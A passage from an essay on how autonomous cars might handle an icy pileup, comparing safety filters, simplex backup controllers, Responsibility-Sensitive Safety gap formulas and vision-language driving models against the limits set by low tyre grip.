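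In 2024, Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute also demonstrated two autonomous cars drifting close together. The chasing car had to avoid hitting the one in front, as a car in a pileup would. But in this kind of drifting the lead car follows a planned line, unlike a car that has just been hit by a lorry.

These demonstrations make it plausible that a hybrid car could control a slide better than most drivers. They are weaker evidence about the snow scene, because slide control starts after the car has chosen its speed. At 100 km/h, the car is going too fast to avoid the wreckage, however well it drifts.

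### Filters and backup controllers

A safety filter leaves the learned planner's plan unchanged unless it breaks a stated limit. In one common design, engineers write each limit as a control barrier function h, which is negative only when the plan breaks the limit. The filter looks for the smallest change to the plan that keeps every h at zero or above.

Lee and Kong (2026), in *Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions*, used such a filter on a learned drifting planner in a racing simulator. Their limits cover the edges of the road, engine power, steering and tyre friction. For friction,

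h = 1 − (F / F_max)²

where F is the force the plan needs from the tyres and F_max is the most they can supply. They asked for six different slide angles and ran 30 laps of a racetrack with each. In about 448 kilometres, the car left the road 41 times and spun five times. All five spins and 35 of the departures came at the two largest angles. Tests with and without the filter showed that it greatly reduced both kinds of failure, though it clearly didn't eliminate them.

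Such a filter depends on the grip it assumes. If a plan needs a tyre force of 15% of the car's weight and the filter assumes a μ of 0.4, as on a wet road, h is 0.86 and the plan passes easily. If the road is actually ice with a μ of 0.09, the correct h is about −1.8, and the car slides while following a plan the filter approved.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller drives while a decision module constantly checks a safety condition. If the condition fails, the module gives full control to a simpler backup controller, and it returns control once the condition holds again with some margin. The advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety argument depends on the check and the backup.

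On ice, the check may come too late. A car doing 50 km/h towards stationary wreckage needs about 25 metres to stop if μ is 0.4. If the module waits until 25 metres remain but μ is actually 0.09, the car still hits the wreckage at 44 km/h, even with the backup braking as hard as the road allows. Even with the right μ, braking may be the wrong response if a lorry is close behind. The backup controller therefore needs a safe default action, and according to premise 5, an icy pileup may not offer one.

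### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known set of formal driving rules. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its central formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The terms are:

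- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_r, the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards
- b_f, the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms of the formula are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

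The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is short. Two cars can't collide without first coming closer than d. As soon as the gap is smaller than d, the rear car must accelerate at no more than a for the time ρ and then brake at b_r or harder. The formula ensures that this response ends without a collision, either with a safe gap again or with the rear car stationary. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small.

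Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s on snow with a friction coefficient μ of 0.2, and the rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it doesn't accelerate. The gap then depends heavily on b_f.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 g, the same as the rear car | 12.5 m |
| 0.4 g, for example on wet asphalt that traffic has cleared | 92 m |
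| 0.8 g, for example on a dry patch | 132 m |
| No limit, so the car may stop dead | 172 m |

A front car that hits a jack-knifed lorry decelerates faster than any realistic limit b_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that then "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". Removing the limit would restore the proof, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to help choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, snow and ice.

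Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined these assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a study supported by Intel, which then owned Mobileye. Their list of possible violations includes a boulder that stops the front car, a road that suddenly ices over, and a front car that swerves to reveal a much slower one. An icy pileup can involve all three, with a wreck in place of the boulder. The researchers also calculated that two cars travelling at 25 m/s need a gap of 727 metres if the rear car can brake at only 0.05 g and the front car's braking has no upper limit.

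RSS also leaves out some of the danger, because it is designed to ensure only that a self-driving car never causes a crash, not that it is never in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car with traffic on all sides, which cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. A car could follow RSS perfectly, stop short of the wreckage and still be hit by a lorry.

Computers can check such proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to prove RSS for driving in a straight line, and carried the proof over to working code. This almost rules out an error in the algebra, but it doesn't make the car ahead any less likely to hit a lorry.

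Proving a controller safe moves the risk from its behaviour to the proof's assumptions. Koopman and colleagues suggest making those assumptions explicit by dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving a safe gap for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set. On a bridge in near-freezing weather, for instance, it should switch to a set that allows for ice even if it hasn't detected any.

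They admit that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but it is an improvement because engineers then know to measure how often the car assumes more grip than it has. That is much easier than searching a neural network for every situation in which it might brake too late.

### Models that state their reasons

RSS and other fixed rules cover only the situations their designers anticipated, while an unusual crash scene may call for common sense. Some developers therefore train driving models to reason in words before they act. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is a vision-language-action model that takes in images and text and produces a driving path. Its training first improves its general understanding of driving scenes, then teaches it to produce actions, and finally strengthens its reasoning and aligns its outputs. NVIDIA also built a dataset of driving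 examples with reasoning for this training.

Such data could include the reasons that ordinary driving recordings leave out, such as that an expert slowed down before a rise because they suspected ice beyond it. A model trained on many such explanations might slow down at other rises where ice is likely, even ones that look quite different.

But a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a sensible action. The explanation could mention that the road may be icy while the car brakes as if it were dry, so testers have to compare the two. A closed-loop test of *Alpamayo-R1* or a similar model would also need to include low grip and vehicles that have already collided to provide evidence about an icy pileup.

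Yang and colleagues tested a related idea on low-grip roads, but without collisions. Every two seconds, their vision-language model classifies the road surface, weather and light from a camera image, and fixed tables convert these classifications into a friction coefficient and a visibility score. A separate MPC controller then drives the car within limits based on RSS and the friction circle.

In the hardest test, in the CARLA simulator, a car ahead braked hard to a stop. Each controller did 18 runs in each set of conditions. The wet runs took place at night in heavy rain, and the snow runs on a clear night. The table gives the number of runs in which the car stayed in its lane and stopped safely.

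| Controller | Dry, μ = 0.8 | Wet, μ = 0.4 | Snow, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC without the safety limits | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| MPC with goals from a vision-language model | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| MPC with limits fixed for a dry road in good visibility | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| MPC with limits adjusted by the vision-language model | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The fixed limits usually left enough room to stop, even on snow. Runs on snow failed because the controller braked and steered as hard as it would on a dry road, and the car slid out of its lane. Adjusting the limits to the surface eliminated these failures in this test.

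The test favoured the adjustable limits in several ways. The vision-language model had trained on images from the same simulator, and Yang and colleagues had chosen its friction values to match the simulated surfaces. On a real road, one value can't describe all snow. The model could also label a surface only "dry", "wet" or "snow", with no label for ice. If it classified black ice as wet, the controller would use a μ of 0.4 and calculate a stopping distance of 25 metres from 50 km/h, when the car would need 109. The car ahead also braked normally, so the test didn't cover a pileup, where the assumption of normal braking fails.

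### Are fixed rules too brittle?

Critics can argue that hand-written rules fail in the situations where a car most needs them. The results with fixed limits on snow support this, as does the incident in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while following its procedure for pulling over. On Interstate 196, Pedro Mata Jr. drove into the median to avoid being hit from behind, which a strict rule against leaving the road would have forbidden.

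The criticism is right about many rules of behaviour, because they describe orderly traffic, but it applies much less to physical limits. A tyre on ice can't exert a force greater than μN, even in a pileup. In Yang and colleagues' snow runs, the friction limit had the right form but the wrong value of μ. Engineers can reduce such failures by using a cautiously low value of μ when the surface is uncertain, and by letting the car break rules of behaviour to avoid a worse crash. RSS already has a principle of this kind, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

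### Can a network learn the physics by itself?

The opposite objection is that a network with enough training will learn the physics, so engineers don't need to write equations. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *At the Limit*. They trained networks to drift a simulated small-scale car, with the car at its standard settings throughout training. When they changed the car's parameters or starting position, or added noise, the networks generally did better than the equation-based controller that had supplied the expert demonstrations. One network also ran more than three times as fast.

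This is a good reason not to assume that equations are always more robust. But the expert was only one controller of its type, and the networks had learned their physics from a simulator that used equations for the tyres. Those physics may differ from those of a real icy road.

Combined changes in conditions are harder for a learned model than single ones. *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) used a predictive controller with a learned model of a tractor and trailer, trained on data with no variation in terrain. When reversing, the vehicle completed all 18 runs on snow and 16 of 18 on slopes, but only 10 of 18 on snowy slopes. Testing snow and slopes only separately would have greatly overestimated how well the system handled them together.

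Physical models can also be inaccurate on ice. *Inertial Steering and Motion Prediction of Tracked Vehicles on Low-Adherence Surfaces* (2026) compared two physical models of a tracked vehicle on an ice rink. The model that included forces predicted the vehicle's position much better than the one that included only geometry, but neither could predict more than five seconds ahead with an error below 5 metres. In five seconds, a car at 100 km/h would travel farther than the distance from the rise to the wreckage.

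A good estimate of grip therefore matters more than the choice between equations and networks. A network can infer grip from how the car has just responded, and an equation can use a value estimated the same way, so neither has an advantage on ice the car has not yet reached. In practice, equations have the advantage that engineers can check them at levels of grip that no recording contains.

### How hybrid today's cars are

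Commercial systems range from Waymo's cars, which have a separate checking layer, to the more end-to-end designs of Tesla and Wayve. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet of fully automated vehicles. If anti-lock brakes and stability control count as fixed rules, almost no car on the road relies only on learned control.

The label "hybrid" is therefore too broad to settle whether the argument applies to a car. Anti-lock brakes can override a learned command to lock the wheels, but not a learned decision to come over the rise at 100 km/h. A layer that only checks whether a path is physically possible would also allow that speed, because a car can drive straight on ice at 100 km/h without exceeding its grip. A car with only these safeguards would still choose its speed before the rise purely statistically.

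A fixed rule could change that decision. RSS includes a principle of taking care where visibility is limited, and engineers could use it to limit the car to 48 km/h, slow enough to stop for wreckage beyond an icy rise. The rule wouldn't require recordings of pileups, and engineers could test it by checking the car's speed at many rises on cold days. They would still have to decide when the car should assume ice.
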